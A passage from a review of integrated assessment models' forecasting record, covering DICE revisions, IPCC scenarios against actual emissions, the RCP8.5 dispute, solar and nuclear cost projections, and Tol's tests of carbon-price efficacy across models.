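Projected output in 2100 rose by a factor of 3.7, which Nordhaus rounds to three and a half. He calls the switch to PPP a major part of this increase, but his step-by-step replacement of the old assumptions shows a smaller effect. Correcting output in 2015, which includes most of the effect of the switch, raised the projection by 35%. The new productivity assumptions then more than tripled it. Economists in the 1980s expected productivity growth to fall sharply after 2025, but by 2017 they expected rapid growth to continue. PPP may also explain some of that change, because it raises measured world growth. Either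 way, the early model's low growth projections are consistent with the hindcast of the American economy, in which DICE's productivity equation also gave values that were too low.

Projected emissions in 2100 hardly changed because the revisions offset each other. Faster productivity growth raised projected emissions by 51%, but lower starting emissions cut them by 20% and a faster decline in CO2 per dollar cut them by 28%.

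The social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $4.54 to $30.98 per tonne, the largest change of all. Both figures are model outputs, so this is not a forecast error either. The 1992 model did not report a social cost of carbon, so Nordhaus calculated it afterwards. A new carbon cycle raised the figure by 66%, a new damage function by 59%, a new way of weighing future welfare by 47%, and higher starting output by 36%. Multiplied together with several smaller changes, these produce an almost sevenfold increase. The welfare weights are partly an ethical choice, so their part of the increase cannot count as the correction of a mistake.

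The revisions to output and warming in 2100 were 1.03 and 1.22 times the standard deviations that Nordhaus and others had calculated for those variables. Nordhaus finds this somewhat reassuring because it means that changes of this size were to be expected. This defence is weak because the standard deviations come from studies of the 2008 and 2016 versions of DICE. They can't show that someone using the model in 1992 could have expected such large revisions. Nordhaus also acknowledges that the final errors may be larger than the revisions so far.

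### Thirty years of IPCC scenarios

The IPCC's reports have drawn on several generations of emissions scenarios, most of which modellers produced with IAMs. The older sets now cover enough past years to be compared with actual growth and emissions.

| Scenario set | Climate policy in the scenarios | Actual CO2 emissions by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SA90 (1990) | Control policies in two of four scenarios | Above the whole range after 2000 |
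| IS92 (1992) | Only policies already adopted | Close to the middle scenarios |
| SRES (2000) | Only policies already adopted | Inside the range, close to the "global sustainability" scenario |
| RCPs (2011) | Varies; four pathways, each with its own forcing in 2100 | Below the highest pathway, RCP8.5 |
| SSP baselines (2017) | None | In the lower part of the range |
| AR6 database (2022) | From none to strict limits on warming | Above the 1.5 °C pathways, which assumed early cuts |
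| CMIP7 scenarios (newest) | Varies | Slightly above all the main scenarios so far |

The names stand for the IPCC's 1990 Scientific Assessment, its 1992 scenarios, its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the IPCC's sixth assessment, and the seventh round of an international comparison of climate models.

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) tested the scenario sets up to the SSPs. It compared their CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry, population, GDP and energy use with records from 1990 to 2017 or 2018. Because starting values differed between databases, for everything except emissions it compared only average annual growth rates. Emissions had grown by 1.7% a year, well inside the range of the three later sets.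 Even the SA90 baseline was close, with projected growth of 1.7% a year between 1985 and 2020 against an actual 1.8%.

Falling inside a range is a weak test when the range runs from a sustainable world to one that burns coal without restraint. Pedersen and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that the middle scenarios came close to what happened. They also show how much errors in different regions offset each other. IS92 and SRES projected too little emissions growth in developing countries and too much in the rich countries of the OECD. Much manufacturing moved from the OECD to developing countries during those years, but they could not establish whether this was the main cause of the errors.

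Errors also cancelled over time. Emissions grew slowly from 1992 to 1998, fast from 1999 to 2012, and slowly again afterwards. Critics in the slow 1990s complained that the scenarios were too high, and critics during the boom that they were too low, but both groups were judging century-long scenarios by a few years of data.

In 2003 Ian Castles and David Henderson argued that SRES had exaggerated growth in poor countries, and hence emissions, by having incomes converge at market exchange rates rather than at PPP. The dispute reached governments and the press. Later research found that the choice of units made little difference to projected emissions. Emissions in developing countries went on to exceed the SRES projections. Pedersen and colleagues calculate that world output grew by 3.4% a year at PPP and 2.8% at market rates between 1990 and 2018.

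Modellers had to pass a check against historical trends to enter the AR6 database, so a good match with earlier years partly reflects that check. The clearest divergence since then is in the strictest pathways, which required the world to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, or 5% a year, to keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) dropped these pathways as outdated in its 2026 assessment, whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Because governments did not make the cuts, this divergence does not show whether the models estimated the response to policy correctly.

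The Global Carbon Project estimates fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026. Total CO2 emissions, including land use, grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. That slowdown is a useful test of the 2016 version of DICE, whose baseline rises from 35.8 billion tonnes in 2015 to 58.2 billion in 2050. Steady growth between those points would give about 41.7 billion tonnes in 2026, 9% above the estimate. Extending growth of 1.7% a year would have given 43 billion tonnes, so DICE has a skill score of about 0.5 against that trend. Assuming no change from 2015 would have been more accurate than DICE, which scores about −1 against that benchmark. These scores come from a single year, when the war in the Middle East reduced oil use.

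### Which factor was wrong?

The Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO2 / energy)

This is true by definition, because everything except emissions cancels out. If growth rates are measured in logarithms, the four rates add up exactly to the growth rate of emissions. Their errors likewise add up to the error in emissions growth, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other.

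According to Pedersen and colleagues, energy use grew by 1.74% a year and CO2 by 1.70% between 1990 and 2017, so CO2 per unit of energy barely changed. Fossil fuels' share of energy use stayed at about 82%. GDP grew by 2.8% a year, so energy use per dollar fell by about 1.1% a year, which accounts for nearly all the decline in emissions per dollar. If GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, the same energy use gives a decline in energy per dollar of about 1.7% a year.

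Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, applied the identity to the baselines in the IPCC's fifth assessment (AR5) and to the SSP baselines. For each factor, they subtracted observed annual growth between 2005 and 2017 from projected annual growth between 2005 and 2020. To match each database, they compared GDP at market exchange rates for the AR5 baselines and at PPP for the SSPs, which avoids the problem in the DICE comparison.

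| Factor | DICE, 1992 projection for 2015 | AR5 baselines from 2005 | SSP baselines from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 7% too low | Accurate | Accurate |
| GDP per person | 20% too low, mostly because of units | Mostly too high, except in Asia | Too high in every region |
| Energy per unit of GDP | DICE has one ratio, CO2 per unit of GDP: 60% too high, partly because of units | Right worldwide, wrong in several regions | Right worldwide, wrong in several regions |
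| CO2 per unit of energy | Included in the ratio above | Slightly too high | Slightly too high, except in Asia |
| Emissions | 18% too high | Growth too high in 83% of baselines | Growth too high in 73% of baselines |

GDP per person was the main source of error. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 almost removes the error in OECD countries, so the financial crisis explains most of it there. It does not explain the error in developing regions, which was roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year. Burgess and colleagues point instead to events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. No modeller could have predicted each of these events, but a growth forecast that makes no allowance for such crises will usually be too high.

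Projected energy per unit of GDP was right for the world as a whole because regional errors cancelled. Most baselines were too high in the OECD and too low in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Some of these regional errors follow arithmetically from errors in projected GDP. Suppose a model projects energy use of 100 and GDP of 100 for a country, which then uses 100 units of energy but has a GDP of only 80. The energy forecast was correct, but projected GDP was 25% too high, which made projected energy per unit of GDP 20% too low. A ministry interested in emissions should therefore check energy per person before attributing a forecast error to either factor.

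The findings seem to conflict, since Pedersen and colleagues found no systematic overestimate and Burgess and colleagues reported one, but the two groups asked different questions. Emissions growth can be slower than in 73% of the SSP baselines and still lie well inside their range. The periods also differ. Pedersen and colleagues include the 1990s and the older IS92 and SRES scenarios, while Burgess and colleagues start in the middle of the boom and end in the slowdown. Both groups found that world GDP grew more slowly than the SSP baselines projected, and this is where their studies overlap most directly.

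If an economy grew more slowly than projected over the fifteen years to 2020, it would have to exceed its projected annual growth by three-quarters of the annual shortfall for the next twenty years to reach the projected level by 2040. A region that should have grown by 3% a year but managed 2% would need 3.75%. Burgess and colleagues consider this unlikely in most of the world. To catch up by 2100 instead, the region would need only 3.19% a year, which is within the range that economists expect.

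### Poor models or successful policies?

Baselines that exclude new climate policy should overestimate emissions if governments then adopt policies that work. People can therefore interpret the gap between projected and actual emissions as evidence of either successful policy or a bad model. Pedersen and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest keeping the old scenarios as counterfactual baselines, but then no one could use observed emissions to prove them wrong.

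The Kaya factors help distinguish between these readings. Climate policy mainly lowers energy per dollar and CO2 per unit of energy, and has at most a small effect on GDP. The errors up to 2017 were mostly in GDP per person, so successful policy explains little of them. The critic's reading doesn't fit well either, because the main fault was in the growth scenarios, which were inputs to the IAMs. Burgess and colleagues note that the early years of growth in the SSPs came from International Monetary Fund projections, which tend to be too high. With the actual GDP figures, the baselines would probably have been much closer to actual emissions, though still slightly too high because of CO2 per unit of energy.

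Apart from CFCs, there is even less reason to think that policy explains the error in DICE. Carbon pricing at its present level has lowered world emissions by 0.6%, on the rough estimate given earlier, which can't account for a projection that was 18% too high in 2015. Subsidies and efficiency standards will have contributed something, but DICE's error was in a ratio that the modeller had chosen in advance. The error looks more like a wrong guess about technology and the structure of the economy than an effect of climate policy.

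The slowdown of the past decade fits the policy reading better. According to Carbon Brief, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. The Global Carbon Project attributes half of the emissions avoided in this way to China. Governments subsidised these technologies heavily, and UNEP reports evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Even so, the two-thirds figure measures what the technologies displaced, and some people would have bought solar panels without any subsidy. Pedersen and colleagues add that American shale gas, which replaced coal for commercial reasons, may have contributed to the slowdown after 2013. (How well the models projected solar and wind is the subject of the next section.)

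### The dispute over RCP8.5

Many studies of climate impacts used RCP8.5, a pathway in which forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100, as the future without climate policy. They compared it with a low pathway to show the benefits of acting. RCP8.5 was a natural choice at the time, since the median AR5 baseline was closer to it than to the other three pathways. The IPCC had officially dropped the label "business as usual" after critics objected to its use in the 1990 scenarios, but the label came back informally with RCP8.5.

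In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that using RCP8.5 as the reference scenario was misleading. Fossil emissions had fallen below those in RCP8.5, and the International Energy Agency's projections to 2040 suggested that the gap would widen. They proposed using RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 instead, which lead to about 3 °C of warming by 2100. Burgess and colleagues agree, mainly because high-emission baselines have coal use per person rising several-fold by 2100, while the agency expected it to decline even if governments adopted no further policies.

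Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the same year. They argued that total emissions up to 2050 would be closer to it than to any other pathway, because its underestimate of land-use emissions would offset its overestimate of fossil CO2. Burgess and colleagues reply that this requires higher future land-use emissions than any of the SSPs contain. The record since then supports their reply. Land-use emissions averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year in 2016–2025, about 21% less than in the previous decade, according to Carbon Brief, although fires have raised them in 2026. Schwalm's group was right that warming depends on accumulated emissions, but their argument works only up to mid-century, after which RCP8.5 depends on the expansion of coal.

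RCP8.5 can still be a reasonable choice for studying how an ice sheet behaves under extreme heating. But it was a mistake to treat it as the likely result of doing nothing, which exaggerates the benefits of climate policy. High warming also remains possible on a lower emissions pathway. Katz-Rosene notes that SSP2-4.5, the SSP pathway closest to actual emissions, leads to about 2.7 °C of warming by 2100, but that some modellers think the same emissions could bring up to 4 °C.

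The newest scenarios, for CMIP7, replace the old upper end, which their designers judged implausible, with a new "High" pathway. Katz-Rosene points out that actual emissions are now slightly above all the main new scenarios, including "High", but he calls the margins "razor thin". The scenarios have hardly begun to separate, and some of the gap may come from the latest upward revision of past fossil emissions. A year or two of emissions above "High" is no more evidence for RCP8.5 than the boom of the 2000s was for the highest SRES scenario.

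### Warming under current policies since 2015

Projections of current policies avoid part of the problem with no-policy baselines, because modellers can update them as governments pass laws. UNEP publishes one each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the world was heading for around 4 °C of warming when governments signed the Paris Agreement a decade ago. UNEP's figure for current policies was 3.1 °C in 2024 and 2.8 °C in 2025. The 2026 figure is still 2.8 °C, or 2.6 °C if countries meet their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

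A fall of more than a degree in eleven years is large, but it is a revision to a projection, like the changes to DICE's projections for 2100. It reflects new laws, cheaper technology, slower growth and better methods. Even a single year's change has more than one cause. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, from an Austrian research institute that contributed to the 2025 report, attributes 0.1 °C of that year's 0.3 °C improvement to changes in method rather than to policy.

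According to the Desdemona Despair summary, fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Greenhouse gas emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. The uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so UNEP does not claim that emissions have peaked. Over the decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion.

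Projections labelled "current policies" also depend heavily on modellers' assumptions. DICE's 2023 baseline has the same label but reaches 3.6 °C in 2100, 0.8 °C more than UNEP's figure. Today's laws give little indication of what will happen in the second half of the century, so each modeller has to assume how policy, growth and technology will continue.

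## Have energy technologies spread and become cheaper as models projected?

In process-based IAMs, the mix of solar panels, gas turbines and reactors depends largely on their costs, so an error in one technology's cost also skews the projected amounts of the others. The largest known cost error is for solar power, which became cheap far sooner than IAMs projected. Carbon capture and nuclear power have fallen short of forecasts, but there is less evidence about how IAMs' own projections for them performed.

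### Learning rates, floors and growth limits

The simplest method is a fixed path, in which the modeller enters a cost for each future year and nothing that happens in the model can change it. Many IAMs instead let costs fall with experience, following Wright's law:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production / starting cumulative production)^(−ω)

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, estimate ω at 0.319 for solar electricity. This implies a learning rate of about 20%, meaning that cost falls by that percentage each time cumulative production doubles, since 2^(−0.319) is about 0.80. Their estimate for wind implies a learning rate of about 13%.

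Wright's law is awkward to use in a model that minimises cost. Building more solar panels makes them cheaper, which makes it worth building still more, so a model with perfect foresight will direct nearly all investment to the technology whose cost falls fastest as more of it is built. Modellers prevent this by limiting how fast a technology can grow and by setting a floor below which its cost can't fall. In some models the cost approaches the floor gradually, so the floor slows the decline well before the cost reaches it.

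Way and colleagues looked for evidence for the floors and found hardly any. They list 22 floor costs for solar systems that modellers published between 1997 and 2020, ranging from $245 to $3,123 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. Ten were higher than the actual average cost in 2020, $883 per kilowatt. A floor published for GCAM in 2017 was $1,995, although the average system that year already cost only $1,432.

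A cost floor can cause the largest errors when the rest of the model is right. One floor published for the POLES model in 2014 was $1,444, when the average system cost $2,393. The table applies that floor to two assumed rates of decline.

| Solar system cost (2020 dollars per kW) | Falling 5% a year | Falling 15% a year, no floor | Falling 15% a year, with floor | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
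| 2014 | 2,393 | 2,393 | 2,393 | 2,393 |
| 2016 | 2,160 | 1,729 | 1,729 | 1,657 |
| 2018 | 1,949 | 1,249 | 1,444 | 1,223 |
| 2020 | 1,759 | 903 | 1,444 | 883 |

If the cost fell by 5% a year, it would not reach the floor until 2024, so a modeller who expected slow progress had no reason to worry about the floor. At 15% a year, which is close to the actual rate, the cost reaches the floor in 2018. The floor makes the projection for 2020 64% too high, compared with 2% without it.

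### Solar power

Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, which nine IAM teams had produced for AMPERE, a model comparison project. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual decline was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it actually cost about $20.

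That average is still more accurate than an assumption of no change, with a skill score of about 0.5. But solar costs had been falling by roughly 10% a year for decades, and extending that trend would have given a projection of about $35. Measured against this benchmark, the average's score is about −13. As with the hindcasts, the 2,905 runs amount to far fewer independent tests, because they come from only nine teams.

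Way and colleagues prefer an unconstrained version of Wright's law with a margin of error. Earlier research had tested it on 50 technologies with about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, and its error ranges were about right up to 20 years ahead. It also did reasonably well in Way and colleagues' own tests on solar, wind and batteries. However, they gave the method actual deployment figures for later years, which no IAM team had in 2010, and they chose technologies already known to have become much cheaper. A forecast for 2020 that other researchers published in 2010 using Wright's law is better evidence, and it came far closer to the outcome than any of the IAM projections.

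A model that overestimates the cost of solar power will usually project too little of it. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig et al., 2017) found that models had consistently underestimated the spread of solar power. It put solar's share of world electricity in 2050 at 30–50%, compared with 5–17% in earlier studies, according to *Solar energy underestimated by a factor of three*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The older range already looks too low. De l'Epine (2025), who works on an international solar power research programme, estimates that the panels in place at the end of 2024 could meet about 10% of world electricity demand.

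IAM projections of solar power were also more conservative than those of other models. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, compared 1,550 scenarios from the IPCC's collections and elsewhere. The IPCC scenarios, most of which come from IAMs, consistently had less solar power and higher capital costs. Much of the variation among scenarios came from differences in who made them, the type of model used and the policy assumptions. Solar capacity in 2050 differed by a factor of about a hundred across all the scenarios, a range so wide that at least one will probably be close to the actual outcome.

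More recent cost projections are lower, but perhaps still too high. In *Are we too pessimistic?*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies published since 2020, few of them based on IAMs. The studies projected that large solar plants would cost $160–630 per kilowatt in 2050. The review puts the actual average at the end of 2023 at about $500 and concludes that many projections for 2050 only match present costs. The $500 figure is uncertain, because the International Renewable Energy Agency, which the review names as its source for past costs, published an average of about $760 for 2023. The whole projected range is below that average.

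### Carbon capture, nuclear power and offshore wind

Way and colleagues report that the cost of carbon capture has not fallen at all, even though oil companies have injected captured CO2 into oil fields for about fifty years to push out more oil. Any model that gave carbon capture and storage a learning rate like that of solar power would have been far too optimistic. The technology has also spread slowly. The International Energy Agency's 2009 roadmap included about 100 large projects by 2020, but only about a quarter of that number were operating by then.

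The roadmap described what strong climate policy would require, and governments did not adopt that policy. Few firms will pay to bury CO2 when they can release it for nothing or for a few dollars a tonne. The shortfall is therefore weaker evidence against the model behind the roadmap than the flat costs are against the assumption that learning would lower costs quickly.

Forecasters have overestimated the growth of nuclear power for even longer. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected thousands of gigawatts of reactors worldwide by 2000, but the world had about 350. Way and colleagues show that American reactors also became more expensive as the industry gained experience, partly because long construction times and delays add greatly to interest payments. A model that holds reactor costs constant would have missed this increase, and one that assumes costs fall with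 experience would have been further off.

These are mostly agencies' forecasts, so they don't establish that IAMs made errors of the same size. But in an IAM, an error in one technology's cost also affects how much the model uses other technologies. LUT University in Finland, whose researchers model energy systems that run mainly on renewables, argues that overestimating the cost of solar power leads models to include more expensive, non-renewable electricity instead. Creutzig and colleagues were surprised that the IPCC's fifth assessment stressed bioenergy and carbon capture without naming solar power as a strategic technology. If an IAM projects too little solar power and too much carbon capture, both errors may therefore come from overestimating the cost of solar.

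Even for renewables, forecasters have not always been too pessimistic. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found that offshore wind farms cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, well within the $2,600–5,700 that studies had projected for 2023. Electricity from rooftop panels cost more on average than the highest projections. The IEA recently cut its forecast for offshore wind growth by about a quarter, citing policy changes, supply bottlenecks and rising costs (*Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*).

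### The energy agencies' projections

Many well-known charts of failed solar forecasts show projections from the IEA, not from IAM teams. The IEA produces these projections with its own energy model and publishes them each year in the *World Energy Outlook*. Its central scenario long assumed the policies that governments had adopted or announced, whereas many IAM runs start from a climate target.

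The IEA's error was at least as large. Its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1–5 GW of solar power in 2015, but it added 50 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism arm. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new edition started from the latest, higher figure for annual installations and then kept installations roughly flat, in effect using the no-change benchmark as the forecast. The 2018 edition even projected that annual additions would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2024 the world was adding 600 GW a year.

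The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) erred in the same direction but has been much more open about its errors. It regularly compares past editions of its *Annual Energy Outlook*, which projects American energy use, with what happened. The scores below come from an earlier edition of this review and cover the reference case, the main projection in each outlook.

| American energy variable | Average error, ignoring sign | Share of projections that were too high |
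|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| Natural gas production | 11.3% | 39.4% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |

The second column of figures shows the bias more clearly. Unbiased projections would be too high about half the time, but the EIA's were too low for wind and solar in at least four cases out of five and too high for coal almost as often. The average error also makes the solar projections look slightly better than they were, because a projection can't be more than 100% too low. For net imports of natural gas, the average error is 285%, mainly because the United States went from being a net importer to a net exporter. Net imports passed through zero during that change, and dividing by a number near zero inflates the percentage error.

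EIA has also published the spread of its errors for each horizon up to 15 years. This is more useful than a single score because it shows how far off a ten-year projection has typically been. IAM teams publish nothing comparable on a regular schedule, although comparing projections with outcomes would be harder for them because they produce thousands of runs under different policies.

The newest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), drops the emphasis on percentage errors in favour of charts and a larger data file. It attributes much of the bias to the design of the EIA's reference case, which assumes that current law stays in force and that tax credits end on schedule. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar several times. The review also attributes some of the bias to state rules that required utilities to buy renewable power and to rapid falls in cost.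 It doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed, which would require rerunning the old model with the credits extended.

Nuclear generation stayed much closer to the projections, as one would expect of a fleet that hardly changed, but recent editions still projected slightly too little. The 2016 and 2017 outlooks both projected 770 terawatt-hours for 2019, and American reactors produced 809, according to EIA's tables. Owners postponed some closures and renewed licences, in some cases with financial support from government. Late changes in policy contributed to this error, as they did to the agency's underestimate of solar power.

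### Did subsidies make solar power cheap?

Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China later subsidised both solar factories and installations. If those subsidies caused the fall in solar costs, modellers who failed to project it may have misjudged government policy more than the technology.

Way and colleagues note that China, the United States, India and Germany had the most wind and solar capacity, though none has the best conditions for either. As explanations, they point to low wages in China and India, low interest rates in Germany, and political will. Creutzig and colleagues conclude that both rapid learning and policies aimed specifically at solar power were crucial.

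How much the subsidies mattered depends on whether experience causes costs to fall. Way and colleagues report that solar generation grew by about 44% a year over thirty years. With their value of ω, Wright's law then gives a fall in cost of 11% a year, since 1.44^(−0.319) is 0.89. If generation had grown by only 10% a year without subsidies, the same law would give a fall of 3% a year, close to the average IAM projection of 2.6%. So if experience does cause costs to fall, a modeller could have had the right learning rate and still missed most of the fall by not foreseeing the subsidies.

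But Wright's law has a rival. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, which was first proposed for computer chips, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much anyone builds. If that is right, solar panels would have become cheap without German or Chinese subsidies, and the modellers' error was entirely about technology. The two laws have forecast costs about equally well in past tests because production of improving technologies usually grows at a fairly steady rate. Time and experience therefore rise together, and the cost record can't show which of them lowers costs.

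Solar panels probably wouldn't have become so cheap if hardly anyone had bought them. Way and colleagues also favour Wright's law, because more effort should bring more progress, but they caution that experience may only be correlated with the real causes, such as research spending. The record supports the view that subsidies helped a great deal, but it isn't enough to calculate what percentage of the cost decline they caused.

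Policy can't explain the errors in all of the models. Even with every German and Chinese subsidy included, a model with a cost floor of $1,444 would still have put solar systems at $1,444 in 2020. Solar costs were also too high in the IAM runs with the strongest climate policy and the fastest technical progress. Those runs mostly used a carbon price, though, which favours whatever cuts emissions most cheaply today. A solar subsidy in 2005 paid for very expensive cuts, and its main benefit came later, through cheaper panels. A ministry that assessed such a subsidy using a model with a high cost floor would have counted the expense but little of that later benefit.

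### Revised assumptions and the record up to 2025

Modellers have lowered their cost floors. In 2020 dollars, the floor in REMIND fell from $853 in 2011 to $656 in 2015 and $491 in 2017, though one set of runs that year used $245. The floor in POLES fell from at least $1,444 in 2014 to $675 in 2018. The European project ADVANCE also changed how IAMs represent wind and solar power, whose output varies with the weather, as *Assessment of wind and solar power in global low-carbon energy scenarios* describes. Other forecasters have made similar revisions. In 2015 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory expected large solar plants to cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050, and by 2024 it expected $700.

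These changes bring the models closer to the record, but they are weak evidence that the next projection will be better. Way and colleagues observe that teams seem to lower a floor after real costs have shown it to be wrong, and give little explanation for the new value. REMIND's floor of $491 may soon fail in turn. On the $500 that Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues report for 2023, costs have practically reached it already, although the higher average of $760 leaves some room. Studies that expect mostly renewable energy still disagree by a factor of four about 2050, with costs from €166 to €720 per kilowatt, according to pv magazine's *Solar PV Capex could fall to $192/kW by 2050* (2026). (Christian Breyer of LUT University worked on this study as well as the review by Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues, so the two are not independent.)

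The IEA's 2025 outlook offers the clearest recent comparison for installations. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the outlook's two main scenarios have the world adding an average of 540 and 650 GW of solar power a year until 2035. De l'Epine puts additions at 600 GW in 2024 and, tentatively, 700 GW in 2025. The projected level is now about right, a great improvement on the older outlooks. But the lower scenario again keeps installations roughly flat, the assumption that failed in edition after edition.

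It could be right this time. De l'Epine warns that manufacturers have built too many factories, that the resulting price war endangers the industry, and that policy, which once drove the market, now holds it back. Prices are low partly because manufacturers are selling at a loss, so some of the latest fall may reverse. A modeller who sets costs to match 2025 prices exactly could then underestimate the cost of solar power.

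## Do emissions respond to carbon prices as strongly as models say?

A model's growth forecast can be wrong while its estimate of a carbon tax's effect is roughly right, because that effect is the difference between two runs with the same growth. Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, has tested such estimates twice, from ten models in 2014 and 24 in 2023. Both tests suggest that many models overestimate how much a carbon price cuts emissions. The second result looks very precise mainly because of a single study, which carries most of the statistical weight. The model runs and the studies also don't measure quite the same thing.

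### Ten models in Europe

Tol (2014), in *Ambiguity reduction by objective model selection*, built statistical emulators of ten large models to estimate what it would cost the European Union to meet its 2030 emissions targets. Each emulator is a small set of equations that imitates one model's results with very little computing. *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* (2026) gives a newer example. Its emulator calculates a single path of emissions directly from a path of carbon prices. If it is given a ceiling on total CO2 instead, it spreads the cuts over time to minimise their cost, discounted at 5% a year.

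To find out which of the ten models deserved the most trust, Tol estimated what recent European emissions would have been without climate policy. He then tested the models against the gap between that counterfactual and actual emissions, which is an estimate of what policy achieved. The models with the lowest cost estimates had the lowest predictive skill.

Models that project low costs for cutting emissions will also predict less accurately if real emissions respond weakly to a carbon price. Suppose the cost of cutting the last tonne rises by $2 for each 1% of emissions cut in one model, and by $8 in another. Firms cut until the last tonne costs as much as the carbon price, so a price of $10 cuts emissions by 5% in the first model and by 1.25% in the second. If the real cut was 2%, the first model is off by 3 percentage points and the second by 0.75. For a 40% cut, the average cost per tonne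 is $40 in the first model and $160 in the second, so a ministry that relied on the less accurate model would expect to pay a quarter of what the other model projects.

The result depends heavily on Tol's estimate of what emissions would have been without policy. If that estimate is too low, he also underestimated what policy achieved, and the low-cost models look worse than they are. The result also comes from one region over a short period. The journal version of *Ambiguity Reduction by Objective Model Selection* (2014) sensibly limits the finding with the words "for Europe in recent times", while the working paper states it without this limit. Tol later described the statistics behind this test as fairly basic.

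### Twenty-four models against five studies

For the 2023 test, Tol used carbon tax efficacy, the percentage cut in emissions from baseline per dollar of carbon price. For each model's runs in the database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment, he divided the 2030 emissions cut by the 2030 carbon price. The averages for the 24 models range from 0.004% per dollar in ICES to 4.88% in COFFEE, with a median of 0.37%. At those rates, a $20 carbon price would cut nearly all emissions in COFFEE and less than 0.1% in ICES.

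He estimated the real response of emissions to carbon prices from five statistical studies of past policy: Metcalf and Stock (2020), Kohlscheen and colleagues (2021), Sen and Vollebergh (2018), Best and colleagues (2020), and Rafaty, Dolphin and Pretis (2020), in *Carbon Pricing and the Elasticity of CO2 Emissions*. He weighted each estimate by one over its squared standard error, so a study with half the standard error counts four times as much. The last column below is calculated from the standard errors in his table.

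| Study | Cut per dollar | Standard error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and Stock | 0.125% | 0.013% | 84% |
| Kohlscheen and colleagues | 0.130% | 0.030% | 16% |
| Sen and Vollebergh | 0.730% | 0.640% | 0.03% |
| Best and colleagues | 2.960% | 0.987% | 0.01% |
| Rafaty and colleagues | 0.110% | 1.779% | Under 0.01% |
| Weighted average | 0.126% | 0.012% | 100% |

Of the 24 models, 21 respond more strongly than this average, and the median model responds three times as strongly. Only IMACLIM, at 0.121%, is close to the average. Its builders emphasise technical inertia and imperfect foresight, which may explain its weak response. Tol had earlier criticised IMACLIM for containing so many distortions that its results are hard to interpret, but he concedes that the real economy is full of distortions too.

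He then converts each model's distance from the average into a probability. All 24 models start out equally likely, and each gets a likelihood that shrinks as its efficacy x moves away from the evidence:

likelihood = exp(−½ × ((x − 0.126) / 0.012)²)

IMACLIM is 0.4 standard errors below the average and scores 0.917. GEMINI, at 0.165%, is 3.25 standard errors above it and scores 0.005. The next closest, TIAM-ECN, scores about two billionths. Dividing each score by the total gives IMACLIM a probability of 99.4% and GEMINI 0.6%, which matches Tol's table (99.5% and 0.5%) to within rounding. The text of his preprint gives IMACLIM 95.5%, but this is probably a mistake, because the remaining models' probabilities add up to far less than the missing 4%.

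This calculation treats each model's average as exact, although Tol's table gives standard errors for those averages too. GEMINI's is 0.051%, based on only five runs. Adding it in quadrature to the evidence's standard error (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a combined error of 0.052%, which puts GEMINI only 0.74 combined errors away from the evidence. Each likelihood also has to be divided by the model's combined error, because a wide bell curve has a lower peak than a narrow one.

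| Model | Runs | Cut per dollar | Standard error | Probability, error of studies only | Probability, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE | 63 | 4.883% | 0.584% | 0% | 0% |
| REMIND | 286 | 0.705% | 0.045% | 0% | 0% |
| GCAM | 47 | 0.612% | 0.082% | 0% | 0% |
| MUSE | 6 | 0.238% | 0.099% | 0% | 8% |
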